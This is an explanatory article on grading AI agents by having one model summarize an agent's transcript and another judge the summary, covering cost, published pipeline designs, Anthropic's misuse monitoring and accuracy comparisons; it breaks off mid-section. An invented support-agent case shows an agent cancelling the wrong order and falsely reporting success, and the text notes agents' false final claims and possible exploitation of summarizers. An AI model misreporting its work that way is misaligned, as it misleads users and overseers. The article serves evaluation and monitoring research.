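# Judging AI agents from summaries of their transcripts

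## What is a summarize-then-judge pipeline, and why is one used?

A summarize-then-judge pipeline grades an AI agent's work with two language models. The first reads the record of what the agent did and writes a short summary. The second reads the summary instead of most or all of the record and decides whether the agent did its job. An agent here is a language model that takes actions, such as running code, clicking through web pages or changing entries in a company's database, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers use this pipeline mostly when agents work for so long that the full record is difficult or impossible to give to a single judge.

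### The record and the judge

A trajectory is the full record of one run. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts as user inputs, reasoning, tool executions and feedback from the environment. In *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking the work of judges, a trajectory is an ordered list of messages from the user, the agent and tools (the outside programs that the agent can call). When an agent works through a screen, the tool results are mostly screenshots. The median item in the benchmark from *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) has 121 steps, each consisting of a screenshot and an action such as clicking or typing.

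Some parts of a trajectory are stronger evidence than others. A raw observation is what a tool or screen returned, unaltered by any model. The agent's reasoning and its messages to the user are its own account of events, which can be wrong.

A judge is a language model that reads a record of a run and returns a verdict or score. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of judges, includes a typical prompt. It contains the instruction and the trajectory, and tells the model to act as a neutral judge, look for errors, and give an explanation followed by a final "true" or "false". Other judges return a number, a list of faults or a choice between two trajectories. All of these verdicts depend on what the user asked for. Lù and colleagues paired recordings of computer work with instructions that the recordings did not satisfy, then withheld the instructions from one judge, the open-weight model Qwen 3.6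 27B. That judge passed 98.9% of the mismatched recordings and the same percentage of the properly matched ones.

The most familiar use of these verdicts is measurement. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, wanted to test web agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. They found that human grading would not scale, so they built a judge that agreed with human graders about 85% of the time. Developers also use judges to filter training data. For a collection of 152,000 demonstrations of phone use, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DigiData*, tuned a judge to accept few bad trajectories. Any trajectory the judge accepted, including a bad one, went into the dataset without further review, while human annotators checked the ones it rejected and kept those they judged acceptable.

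Reinforcement learning is a training procedure that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, and the verdict can be used as the reward. Wang and colleagues describe this as common practice but suspect it is fragile.

Monitoring has a somewhat different purpose, which is to find out whether anyone is misusing the system. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a February 2025 Anthropic post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system that compresses each interaction from up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred. (A token is a word fragment, the unit in which models read text and providers charge for it.) A model then reads the summaries of one user's interactions together and flags patterns for human review. Hundreds of summaries fit into one input, so the model can detect misuse that a judge of single runs could not, such as a click farm, where each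 click looks innocent on its own.

A summarize-then-judge pipeline can be written as J(S(T)), where T is the trajectory, S is the summarizer and J is the judge. Here S(T) includes the request, since a verdict means little without it. Full-context judging, which gives the judge the whole trajectory in one input, is J(T). In the pipeline, J cannot recover anything that S drops or distorts. An ideal judge would gain nothing from the summary, because it could produce S(T) from T itself. Summarizing can therefore help only where real judges fall short of that ideal.

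### Length

The most obvious problem is that a model can accept only a limited amount of input. For *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected 50 failed agent runs whose records have a median size of 286,000 tokens, and they note that such logs can reach millions. Their count includes configuration files and test outputs as well as the trajectory itself, so it overstates what a judge strictly needs. Earlier, in *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) gave agent logs to eight models, and three could not take in the software-engineering logs, which averaged over 600,000 tokens. Newer models have replaced all eight, but even a million-token window would not have held the longest of those logs.

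Summarizing is one of several ways to handle long transcripts. *MemTrace* (2026), a study of errors in language models' memory systems, kept only the latest 600,000 tokens of each log for one of its baselines. This takes little compute, but it loses any fault that came before the cutoff. Another option is to store the trajectory as files and let the judge open parts of it with tools, as Raj and colleagues did.

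If a summarizer has the same context window as the judge, a record too long for the judge is also too long for the summarizer, which has to process it in pieces. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluator that assesses a trajectory in batches and merges the results. *MemTrace* tried a similar method, in which a model updated a running memory after each chunk of the log and answered from the final memory. The paper excluded this method from its comparison as far too slow and poor in performance, but gave no figures.

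A judge can also do poorly on a transcript that fits in its context window. Wang and colleagues showed judges pairs of trajectories and asked which was better. Accuracy held fairly steady for inputs under 4,000 tokens and fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. This is current evidence for the effect, but it is limited because few of the inputs can have been that long. No single trajectory in the benchmark reaches 30,000 tokens and the averages are all below 7,000, so the longest inputs must be pairs of unusually long trajectories. Long runs may also be harder to judge for reasons other than length.

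Raj and colleagues found similar evidence when they asked judges for the root cause of a failure, which is harder than deciding pass or fail, and tracked how much of the log each judge opened. On logs with a median of 100,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.8 had read about 20,000 distinct tokens when it gave its first answer. When prompted to keep searching, it reached about 24,000, and its score (a weighted F1, which combines precision and recall) rose from 0.482 to 0.543. This suggests that the judges settled on an answer before reading all the useful evidence. Because they chose what to open, the result does not show what they would have missed with the whole log in front of them.

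*AgentHorizon* gives an example of such evidence. The instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but somewhere in a 115-step recording the agent inserts a pentagon instead. It then recolours and exports the logo exactly as requested, so the shape is the only error. A judge that misses this error in 115 screenshots might well catch it in a 200-word summary that mentions the pentagon.

Summarizing moves the long reading from the judge J to the summarizer S, which must then notice the relevant details. If S is the same kind of model as J, it is not obvious why it should do better. It might if it reads the transcript in short pieces or has a list of things to look for. It might do worse because it has to decide what matters before anyone has asked a specific question about the run. The argument that summarizing improves accuracy depends mainly on whether S does better, and only a direct comparison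 of J(T), the judgment from the full transcript, with J(S(T)), the judgment from the summary, can settle it.

### Cost

A summarize-then-judge pipeline often doesn't save money, even though shorter inputs are cheaper to judge. For example, a trajectory might have 100,000 tokens and its summary 2,000. We measure costs in units of the price of one token read by the judge. Providers generally charge more for output than for input, and we assume here that a written token costs five times as much as a read one. We leave out the judge's instructions and written verdict because they cost about the same with or without the summary.

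A single full-context verdict then costs 100,000 units. In the pipeline, if both models have the same prices, it costs 100,000 units for the summarizer to read the transcript, 10,000 for it to write a 2,000-token summary, and 2,000 for the judge to read that summary, for a total of 112,000. The pipeline is slightly more expensive for a single verdict because the summarizer must still read the whole transcript.

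Two things change the result. One is a cheaper summarizer. The other is reuse, where several verdicts draw on one summary. If the summarizer's prices are a fraction r of the judge's, and the judge gives n verdicts on the same run, the costs are:

- full-context judging: 100,000 × n
- the pipeline: 110,000 × r + 2,000 × n

The pipeline is cheaper than judging the full transcript from the second verdict onwards if the summarizer and judge have the same price (r = 1), and from the first verdict if the summarizer's price is a tenth of the judge's.

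Prompt caching narrows the cost gap. With caching, the provider stores its processing of a long input and charges less when a later call to the same model begins with the same text. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the first of ten full-context verdicts costs 100,000 units and the other nine cost 10,000 each.

| Case | Full-context judging | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, equal prices | 100,000 | 112,000 |
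| One verdict, summarizer at a tenth of the price | 100,000 | 13,000 |
| Ten verdicts, equal prices | 1,000,000 | 130,000 |
| Ten verdicts, equal prices, trajectory cached | 190,000 | 130,000 |

With caching, the pipeline breaks even only at the third verdict, and its advantage over ten verdicts is about one and a half times instead of nearly eightfold. Caching doesn't help with a panel of different models, because each model has to process the trajectory separately.

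One run often needs several verdicts, which can all use the same summary. This happens when a judge scores a ten-criterion rubric one call at a time, or when a developer revises the rubric and grades old runs again. But much repeated evaluation involves new runs. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that evaluate their agents again after each change of prompt, tool or model. The changed agent produces new trajectories, and each one needs a new summary. The saving then has to come from using a cheaper model as the summarizer, so the weaker model does the reading in which evidence is easiest to miss.

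Phan and colleagues avoid paying for a summarizer by using fixed rules to shorten trajectories to 50,000 characters, then calling a judge once. On 73 failed runs, their method cost $0.42 with GPT-5-mini as the judge, while an existing method that makes several calls per run cost $2.46 with the same model. Part of the difference came from shorter outputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shorter inputs. It also doesn't test model-written summaries. Large judges cost far more on long logs. Raj and colleagues paid an average of $1.59 per run for a single answer from Claude Opus 4.8 and $2.22 for one from GPT-5.5, even though the judges opened only part of the log.

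### An invented example: two orders

In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's support agent to cancel order 1182 and keep order 1183. The agent looks up the account and works through the shop's system for 20 steps without a problem, then cancels order 1183 at step 21. At step 22 it tries to cancel order 1182, and the tool returns "error: order locked". In its final message, the agent tells the customer that 1182 is cancelled. The right verdict is a fail, because the customer has lost the order she wanted, still has the one she didn't, and doesn't know either of these things.

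Four summarizers might write the following.

| What the summary does | Text of the summary |
|---|---|
| Reports the run accurately | The agent cancelled order 1183, which the customer wanted to keep, and its attempt to cancel order 1182 returned "error: order locked". It then told the customer that 1182 was cancelled. |
| Omits step 21 | The agent tried to cancel order 1182, and the tool returned "error: order locked". It then told the customer that 1182 was cancelled. |
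| Invents a confirmation number | The agent cancelled order 1182 and received confirmation number 40917. It then told the customer that 1182 was cancelled. |
| Restates the final message as fact | The customer asked the agent to cancel order 1182 and keep order 1183. The agent cancelled order 1182 as requested. |

An omission is a fault that appears in the trajectory but not in the summary. Leaving out step 21 may not change the verdict here, because the judge can still see the error and the false assurance that followed it. But it hides the more damaging of the agent's two actions from anyone who wants to repair the harm or count the faults. If order 1182 had not been locked, the same omission would have made the run look flawless to the judge. The result would have been a false pass, which is a failed run that the judge marks as successful.

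The confirmation number is an unfaithful statement because the trajectory does not support it. Anyone with the trajectory could search for 40917 and find nothing, but the judge does not have the trajectory, and a specific number looks like something a tool returned.

A summary that restates the agent's final message produces a repeated claim, an unverified assertion by the agent that the summary presents as fact. This is harder to catch by searching the trajectory, because the agent did make the claim there. For example, a summary might say "The agent cancelled 1182", which is false, when the accurate statement is "The agent told the customer that it had cancelled 1182". Similarly, Xue and colleagues excluded agents' final responses from their judge's input because they had observed that those responses were prone to hallucination.

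The summary with the invented number and the one with the repeated claim also leave out step 21. If either had included it, the judge would have had grounds to fail the run despite the summary's other error.

The summary that restates the final message would also be accurate for a different run, in which the agent cancelled 1182 and left 1183 alone. If S turns a faulty run and a clean run into the same text, J receives the same input for both and cannot tell them apart, however capable it is. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured something close to this by inserting single faults into correct runs on a simulated support desk. A judge with 14 billion parameters saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. On four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, and it flagged the clean versions of those runs at exactly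 the same rates. Its paired discrimination, meaning how often it flags faulty runs minus how often it flags their clean versions, was therefore zero. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs. The test used no summarizer, so it is indirect evidence about pipelines. It corresponds to the extreme case of a summary that adds nothing to the agent's last message.

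## How are existing pipelines built?

Working pipelines fall between full-context judging and Mohammadi's judge, which received only a request and a final reply. They differ in what the summarizer receives, what it is prompted to write, and how much raw material still reaches the judge.

*Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early, related pipeline. One model captions a screenshot, usually only the last of the run, and a text-only model judges the run from the caption, the instruction and the list of actions. Later designs summarize many steps.

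### Phone agents: a short text for every step

Sun and colleagues built the DigiData judge to check demonstrations of phone use and to score agents on a benchmark. A phone run produces a screenshot and a list of interface elements at every step, and they did not want to put all of these into one prompt.

The summarizer handles one step at a time. It receives the user's goal, the agent's action, the screenshots before and after the action, and a list of the buttons, text fields and other elements on each screen. A green circle on the first screenshot marks where the agent tapped, and a green arrow marks a swipe. The summarizer is told that the element lists may be incomplete and that the screenshots take priority. It writes three parts of up to 100 words each, describing the screen before the action, the screen after it, and the changes that matter for the goal. It is instructed to include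 subtle changes but leave out anything unrelated to the goal.

The judge receives the goal, all of these texts in order, and the first and last screenshots of the run with their element lists. It gets everything in between only as text. Each middle screen appears in two texts, as the "after" of one step and the "before" of the next, so the summarizer has a second chance to include a detail it missed.

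In one of the paper's sample tasks, the user wants a new folder called "Mountains" in a photo app, with the most recent photo of a mountain landscape moved into it. The last screen can confirm that the folder exists and contains a mountain photo, but only the earlier screen with the whole gallery can show whether there was a newer one. If the summarizer's text leaves that out, the judge can't tell whether the agent moved the right photo.

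The judge's prompt also defines success, and some of its rules are strict. The agent has to reach the whole goal and not undo it later, and its decision to stop doesn't count as proof that it finished. Other rules are lenient, so a pass doesn't always mean that the user got what they asked for. The judge may assume that a save worked if the agent pressed the save button. It should also pass a run in which the agent took the right steps but something external blocked it, such as an item being unavailable. In the invented example of the two orders, this rule might excuse the failure to cancel the locked order 1182, but not the cancellation of order 1183.

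Sun and colleagues tested the judge on runs of their own agent. For each of 327 goals, they sampled one failed run and, where they could find one, one successful run. This gave them 327 failures and 229 successes, all labelled by people. A judge that marked every run as a failure would have scored an accuracy of 0.59 on this set.

| Judge | Accuracy | Precision on success | Recall on success | Share of failed runs it rejected |
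|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Scout, fine-tuned | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

Fine-tuning Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, cut false passes from about 75 to about 26 but raised the number of successful runs it wrongly rejected from about 25 to about 48. Sun and colleagues trained only the judge, not the summarizer, so the improvement must come from how the judge uses its input. Part of it is probably greater strictness, since the training set had more than three failures for every success. But strictness alone would not normally raise accuracy by five points, so the untuned judge was probably missing signs of failure in its input.

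The tuned judge's lower recall makes sense for checking a dataset. Before any filtering, 94.6% of the human demonstrations in DigiData achieved their goal. If each judge's error rates on agent runs carried over to these demonstrations, then out of every 1,000, the untuned judge would accept about 842 good ones and 12 bad ones, and the tuned judge about 747 good ones and 4 bad ones. The tuned judge would send roughly 100 more to human annotators, who can accept the good ones, and would let about 8 fewer bad ones into the dataset.

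The benchmark scores are harder to interpret. Human graders put the best agent's success rate at 47.3%, and GPT-4o as the judge put it at 53.6%. But a judge with the error rates the table lists for GPT-4o should have passed only about 46% of that agent's runs. Either GPT-4o was more lenient on the benchmark than on the test set, or the two success rates cover different goals. The second explanation is quite possible, because the automated version of the benchmark uses only about half of the goals.

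The paper doesn't report how GPT-4o scores when it sees every screen, so we can't tell whether summarizing raised or lowered its score of 0.89. That comparison would probably have been feasible, because the human demonstrations average only 9.2 steps.

### Browser exploration: text and nothing else

*NNetNav* (Murty, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains browser agents without human demonstrations, using a judge that is given no raw screens. A model explores a website for up to 40 steps while playing a made-up user. Every four steps, a model is prompted to guess an instruction that the run so far would satisfy, and the judge scores how well the run satisfies it. If the score is too low, the program abandons the exploration. Otherwise it stores the run and the instruction as a training example and carries on. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 70B did all of these jobs.

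The summarizer receives one action and the page's accessibility tree (a simplified text version of the page, of the kind screen readers use) from before and after the action. It writes one or two sentences about what changed. Unlike DigiData's summarizer, it gets no goal, because none exists yet. The judge then reads the guessed instruction and the list of these summaries.

NNetNav's judge rates the run from 1 to 5. A 5 requires a run without errors, while a 4 allows minor errors or a task that is "more than 70% completed". The published method doesn't give the cutoff for turning the rating into a yes or a no, but *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), a benchmark of judges for web agents, follows the original code and counts 4 or more as success. This standard is generous. For example, one sample instruction in NNetNav's prompts is to add five items to a cart, and an agent that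 adds four has completed 80% of the task and could pass.

The guessed instruction creates another problem because the labelling prompt and the judge receive the same summary. Suppose the agent puts a phone charger in the cart and the summarizer writes that it added a phone case. The labelling prompt would then produce "add a phone case to the cart", and the judge would accept the run as a perfect match. In the notation of the previous section, the judge compares S(T) with an instruction made from S(T). It can catch an aimless run, which is most of what Murty and colleagues need at this stage, but it has almost no chance of catching an unfaithful statement in the summary.

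This circularity doesn't arise when the instruction comes from somewhere else. Murty and colleagues also use the judge to choose among several attempts at a stored instruction, and a wrong description of a new attempt can at least conflict with that instruction. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues tested a rebuilt version of the judge on existing benchmark tasks. According to experts, only about half of the runs it passed had succeeded, and the circularity can't explain that result.

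NNetNav's summarizer describes each step once, and the pipeline reuses that description many times. The exploring model reads the descriptions to decide what to do next, and the labelling prompt and the judge read them again at every checkpoint. In a 40-step run, a description from the first four steps can go through ten rounds of labelling and judging. Such reuse makes a pipeline cheaper even when its models are priced the same.

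### Web agents: descriptions that select screenshots

WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues built for live websites, also has a model describe every screen, but it uses the descriptions mainly to choose which screenshots the judge will see.

The process has three stages:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, meaning the requirements that the user stated explicitly. For a restaurant search these might be the location and the minimum rating. The prompt forbids adding requirements that the user didn't state.
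2. For each screenshot, a model receives the image, the task and the key points. It describes the image in detail, reasons about whether it shows a necessary step or important evidence, and gives it a score from 1 to 5. Screenshots that score 3 or more go through.
3. The judge receives the task, the key points, the list of all the agent's actions, the selected screenshots and the model's reasons for selecting them. It returns "success" or "failure".

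WebJudge is therefore a hybrid. As in DigiData, a summarizer reads every screen and writes about it, but the judge also sees the selected screens, along with the reasons the summarizer wrote for them.

Xue and colleagues wanted the images because a short description can hide an error. For example, under the instructions for their own benchmark, the judge must fail a run if the user asks for items between $25 and $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0–$200. A short description could easily be "the agent applied a price filter", which is true but omits the error, whereas the judge can read the numbers in a screenshot.

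Unfaithful statements do less damage in this design than in a text-only one. If the summarizer misreads a price, the judge can check the image. Omissions are still a problem, because a screenshot with a score of 2 is dropped along with its description. The summarizer also scores each image without seeing the earlier screens, so it could reject a screen that matters only because of something that happened ten steps earlier. For example, a cart with three items looks harmless unless one knows that it previously held four.

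The action list gives some protection here because it covers every step, but it records only what the agent clicked or typed, not how the website responded. If the two orders from the invented example were on a web page and WebJudge dropped both important screenshots, the judge could still see that the agent clicked "cancel" on order 1183, but it wouldn't see the error message for order 1182.

WebJudge needs one model call per screenshot plus two more, and runs by an agent like OpenAI's Operator often exceed 100 screenshots. Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples from four larger models to describe and score the screenshots, and kept a large model for the key points and the verdict. This cut the number of large-model calls to two per run, whatever its length, without reducing agreement with human graders. The small model is an example of the cheap summarizer in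 the cost calculation above. It may work partly because it only has to recognize which screens matter, and a stronger model then reads them.

### Misuse monitoring: summaries of summaries

DigiData, NNetNav and WebJudge evaluate whether an agent completed a task. Sumers and colleagues' system instead looks for misuse, using two levels of summaries.

At the first level, the summarizer reads an entire interaction, which consists of a prompt and the model's output and can mix text with images. It writes a structured summary covering the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. Sumers and colleagues keep the exact prompt secret so users can't design attacks on the summarizer. Agents under evaluation could in principle exploit a summarizer too, but the other three papers print their prompts in full.

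At the second level, the model that reads one user's summaries together reports the types of use it finds and analyses their possible harms, citing representative interactions. It also assigns a harm class, based on several tiers that its prompt defines with examples, and Anthropic uses this class to decide what human reviewers should look at. Anthropic can also have the summarizer classify individual interactions. The prompt includes an instruction to flag clearly harmful behaviour even if the definitions don't mention it. In one case the system flagged attempts to buy precursors for explosives, which the specification hadn't explicitly covered.

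The second model receives no raw material, but human reviewers can read the original interactions. A reviewer first reads the report on a user. If the reviewer agrees that it points to a possible violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample helps because the model that wrote the report also chose the citations, and it could have picked the few interactions that fit its conclusion. This procedure is better at catching false alarms than missed harm. If the first-level summaries leave out what a user did, the report may show no sign of a violation, and a reviewer may never open the originals. Anthropic also runs ordinary classifiers on the same traffic, which may catch some of those cases.

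Sumers and colleagues also had members of Anthropic's safeguards team compare first-level summaries, written by the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original interactions. Some interactions came from real use and others from staff who were trying to misuse the system. The raters judged whether each summary was accurate, meaning free of invented content, and whether it was complete, answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". They rated 96% of the summaries "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% for completeness.

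This check compares summaries directly with full records, which the DigiData and NNetNav papers do not report doing. But it tested only whether a summary was good enough to determine harm. A summary that mixed up orders 1182 and 1183 might pass, since cancelling either order is harmless in the relevant sense, but the error would make a verdict on whether the agent did its job unreliable. "Mostly" also allows minor deficiencies, which may matter for other purposes.

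The remaining errors also matter less when a model reads many summaries at once. If 4% of the 300 summaries behind a report have serious inaccuracies, the other 288 can still show that a user is running a click farm. A judge of a single run has only one summary, so it has no others to offset an error. The audit doesn't cover the second-level reports, which Sumers and colleagues found harder to assess because they contain more abstract conclusions. Sumers and colleagues also measured precision and recall for the harm classes against reviewers' decisions, but they give no figures.

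At the time of the post, Anthropic was extending the system to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Little later information is available, and the two sources described here give no new measurements. According to Anthropic's overview, *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company enforces its usage policy with human review and classifiers built from Claude models. *Safeguarding Claude*, a secondhand outline on the programming site C# Corner, lists hierarchical summarization among Anthropic's monitoring tools and gives influence operations as an example of what it detects.

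### What the choices trade against each other

A summarizer that reads two screens at a time stays within its context limit however long the run is, but the judge's input grows with every step. At 300 words per step, the maximum in DigiData's format, a run of 121 steps (the median in *AgentHorizon*) would produce 36,300 words. That is roughly 48,000 tokens, well past the point where Wang and colleagues saw judges become unreliable. NNetNav's one or two sentences per step, at perhaps 40 words, would come to about 6,500 tokens for the same run, with much less room for detail. Anthropic's first-level summaries are a few hundred tokens regardless of the run's length, so they have to leave out most steps of a long run.

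Step texts also leave the judge to connect events that are far apart. If an agent submits the same payment at steps 8 and 19, the texts for both steps can be accurate, but neither will mention a duplicate, so the judge has to notice it. A summarizer that reads the whole run could report the duplicate, though it might also miss it.

Designers disagree about whether to give the summarizer the goal. Pan and colleagues withheld the instruction from their captioner because including it made the model more likely to describe things that the task called for but that weren't on the screen. Sun and colleagues included the goal. I think the case for including it is fairly strong when space is short, because 100 words can't cover everything on a busy phone screen, and a model without the goal has no good way to choose which details to include.

 

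Goal-focused summaries tend to omit side effects. Suppose an agent changes a phone's wallpaper as requested but also switches off the morning alarm. DigiData prompts its summarizer to ignore elements unrelated to the goal and its judge to ignore irrelevant steps, so the run passes even though the user's alarm is now off. NNetNav's summarizer isn't given a goal, so it would be more likely to mention the alarm.

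| Design | What one summary covers | Focus | What reaches the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiData (Sun and colleagues) | One step | The user's goal | Text for every step, plus the raw first and last screens |
| NNetNav (Murty and colleagues) | One step | General: any change to the page | Text only |
| WebJudge (Xue and colleagues) | One screenshot | The user's task and its key points | Selected raw screenshots with reasons, plus the full action list |
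| Anthropic's monitoring (Sumers and colleagues) | One whole interaction, then many from one user | Intent, outcomes and possible harm | Text only, though human reviewers can open the originals |

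## Do verdicts on summaries match human verdicts as well as verdicts on fuller records?

Testing whether summaries help or hurt requires two judges that grade the same runs from different inputs, plus human labels to check both. Several studies come close to this design, with mixed results. On web agents, a judge that read summaries did clearly worse than one that read part of the raw record. But a judge that read a caption of the last screenshot did as well as one that saw the screenshot, and a controlled study of search results found almost no loss with a strong model.

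### Two judges with the same model

For AgentRewardBench, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four web agents on five existing benchmarks, with tasks ranging from online shopping to office work on a business platform. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning from the runs. They recorded whether each run succeeded, whether the agent took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it kept repeating the same actions. On a subset of the runs, a second expert agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time, so even a very good judge would probably disagree with these labels on about one run in ten. The team then tested 12 judges on the 1,106 runs not set aside for development.

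Two of these judges use Llama 3.3 70B. The rebuilt NNetNav judge reads model-written summaries of how the page changed at each step. The team's own, simpler judge reads the agent's actions and reasoning at every step and the accessibility tree of the last page, without a summarizer.

The summary judge had 52.5% precision and 82.4% recall on successful runs, while the simpler judge had 67.7% precision and 79.0% recall. For every 100 runs that succeeded, the summary judge therefore wrongly passed about 75 failed runs, and the simpler judge about 38. The table gives the same conversion for four other judges from the benchmark.

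| Judge | What it reads | Precision on success | Recall on success | False passes per 100 successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNetNav, Llama 3.3 70B | Summaries of page changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 75 |
| Simple, Llama 3.3 70B | Actions, reasoning, last page | 67.7% | 79.0% | 38 |
| Simple, GPT-4o mini | Actions, reasoning, last page | 61.5% | 86.1% | 54 |
| Simple, Qwen2.5-VL | Actions, reasoning, last page | 64.3% | 89.8% | 50 |
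| Pan and colleagues' design, GPT-4o | Actions, reasoning, caption of last screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% | 34 |
| Pan and colleagues' design, GPT-4o | Actions, reasoning, last screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 34 |

Experts labeled about 295 of the 1,106 runs as successful. The summary judge passed roughly ten more of these than the simpler Llama judge did, but it also passed about 110 more of the runs the experts had labeled as failures.

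The two judges also differ in what they count as success. NNetNav's judge uses the lenient rating scale described earlier, while the simpler judge answers a yes-or-no question. A more lenient standard would produce more false passes even if the summaries were perfect. But leniency probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the simple judges with GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-VL found more of the successful runs than the summary judge, yet made far fewer false passes. The models differ, so this is only a rough check.

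The gap also varies with the kind of task. On AssistantBench, where the agent has to find information on the live web, the summary judge passed 24 runs, 5 of them correctly. The simpler judge passed 8 runs and was correct on 6. This is possibly because these tasks end with an answer in words, which doesn't change the page, so a summarizer that describes page changes could easily leave it out. On VisualWebArena, where tasks depend on pictures, the gap in precision was only about five points. Neither Llama judge could see the pictures, which may be why raw text helped less there.

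A larger problem is that the simpler judge doesn't see the full trajectory either. It gets the agent's actions and reasoning at every step, but only the last page. So the test compares a summary of every page with a raw record that leaves out nearly all of them. NNetNav's judge also doesn't get the agent's reasoning, which Lù and colleagues found that judges often believe when it is wrong.

Lù and colleagues concluded that removing the models that caption or summarize doesn't make a judge worse. That seems right for the designs they tested, but it may not hold for a summarizer like DigiData's, which writes more and is given the user's goal, because none of the 12 judges used that kind of summarizer.

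### A caption in place of a screenshot

The two versions of Pan and colleagues' judge make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether the judge gets the last screenshot or a caption of it. Both use GPT-4o, and both are given the agent's thoughts and actions. Overall precision is 67.6% with the screenshot and 67.7% with the caption.

The caption could still have left out something important, because it replaced only a small part of the input, and that part may not affect the verdict much. Lù and colleagues tested this by removing the last page from the input to their simple GPT-4o mini judge. Precision was 60.7% without the page, 61.5% with its accessibility tree and 64.5% with its screenshot. Recall fell more, to 73.9% without the page from 86.1% with the tree and 78.3% with the screenshot. If a judge can keep most of its precision without the page, a mediocre caption could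 have little effect on the overall score.

Although the two versions tied overall, their results differed by type of task. On VisualWebArena, the version with the screenshot found 63 of 79 successful runs and made 40 false passes, while the version with the caption found 56 and made 44. On the business tasks of WorkArena++, the caption version found more successes, 22 of 52 against 16, with 11 false passes each. The counts are small enough that chance could explain these differences, but some loss on visual tasks is to be expected when a caption replaces a screenshot.

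The same experiment with GPT-4o mini provides a weak argument for giving judges less information. Precision was 62.1% with both the accessibility tree and the screenshot, lower than with the screenshot alone. Lù and colleagues suggest that the extra information distracted the judge. But recall went up, and the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 70.6% and 70.8%, a difference I wouldn't read much into.

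### Selected screenshots against all of them

Xue and colleagues compared WebJudge with other judges on runs of six web agents. At least two people labelled each run, and a third settled any disagreement. WebJudge's verdicts matched the human verdicts 83.6% of the time with GPT-4o and 85.7% with o4-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers.

The most interesting comparison is with the judge from WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark. It is the closest of the three to full-context judging because it receives every screenshot, although it gets the agent's final response instead of the list of actions. Pan and colleagues' judge receives the last screenshot and the actions. The averages below cover only the five agents that all three judges graded.

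| Judge | Screenshots it sees | Agreement with humans, GPT-4o | Agreement with humans, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge | Selected | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| WebVoyager's judge | All | 73.9% | 78.7% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge | Last only | 78.4% | 79.5% |

Agreement rates overstate how good a judge is when most runs fail. Only about 41% of these agents' runs succeeded, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would agree with people about 59% of the time. A fourth judge, from a project called AgentTrek, agreed with people on 66.9% of the runs of three weaker agents, which is less than the roughly 70% it would have scored by marking every run as a failure.

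Seeing every screenshot didn't make WebVoyager's judge better, but the length of the record isn't the only reason. Xue and colleagues attribute many of that judge's false passes to false claims in the agents' final responses, which WebJudge doesn't read. A fairer comparison with WebJudge would have used a judge that saw all the screenshots and the list of actions but not the final response.

Runs by OpenAI's Operator provide some separate evidence about length. As the number of steps rose, agreement with human verdicts fell sharply for WebVoyager's judge but stayed fairly high for WebJudge, even at 80 steps. Pan and colleagues' judge also got much worse on longer runs. Too much input can't be the reason, since it is given one screenshot however long the run is. Xue and colleagues attribute its decline to the intermediate screens it misses. Long runs can therefore reduce agreement whether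 a judge is given everything or too little. They may also be harder to grade from any input.

Moving from GPT-4o to o4-mini raised the agreement of WebVoyager's judge with human verdicts by 4.8 points and WebJudge's by 2.8. Both models are now old. If judges that see the whole record gain more from each model improvement, the gap between them and judges that see summaries may be smaller today.

WebJudge also did well on AgentRewardBench. With the same version of GPT-4o, its precision was 73.7%, compared with 69.8% for the simple judge. With o4-mini it reached 82.0%, but only by being strict. The pass rates that Xue and colleagues report imply that on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, it found about 58% of the successful runs, while the simple GPT-4o judge found 89%. A strict judge is useful for choosing training examples but is a poor way to measure an agent. On WebArena, experts put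 the success rate of an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 55.1%, and the strict judge put it at 33.3%.

A later check by another team found a similar level of agreement. In *StructAgent*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a WebJudge-style evaluator on Qwen3.5-27B and compared its verdicts with human labels on 150 runs. It agreed with the human labels on 129 of them (86%), wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14. With so few runs, the margin of error is about six points either way, which is too wide to show whether the newer model improved agreement.

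These results are stronger support for having a model choose the evidence than for having it rewrite the evidence, because WebJudge still bases its final verdict on raw screenshots.

### A controlled test on search results

The experiment that best isolates the effect of summarizing uses search results rather than agents. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues, 2025) studied how well models rate a document's relevance to a query on a scale from 0 to 3.

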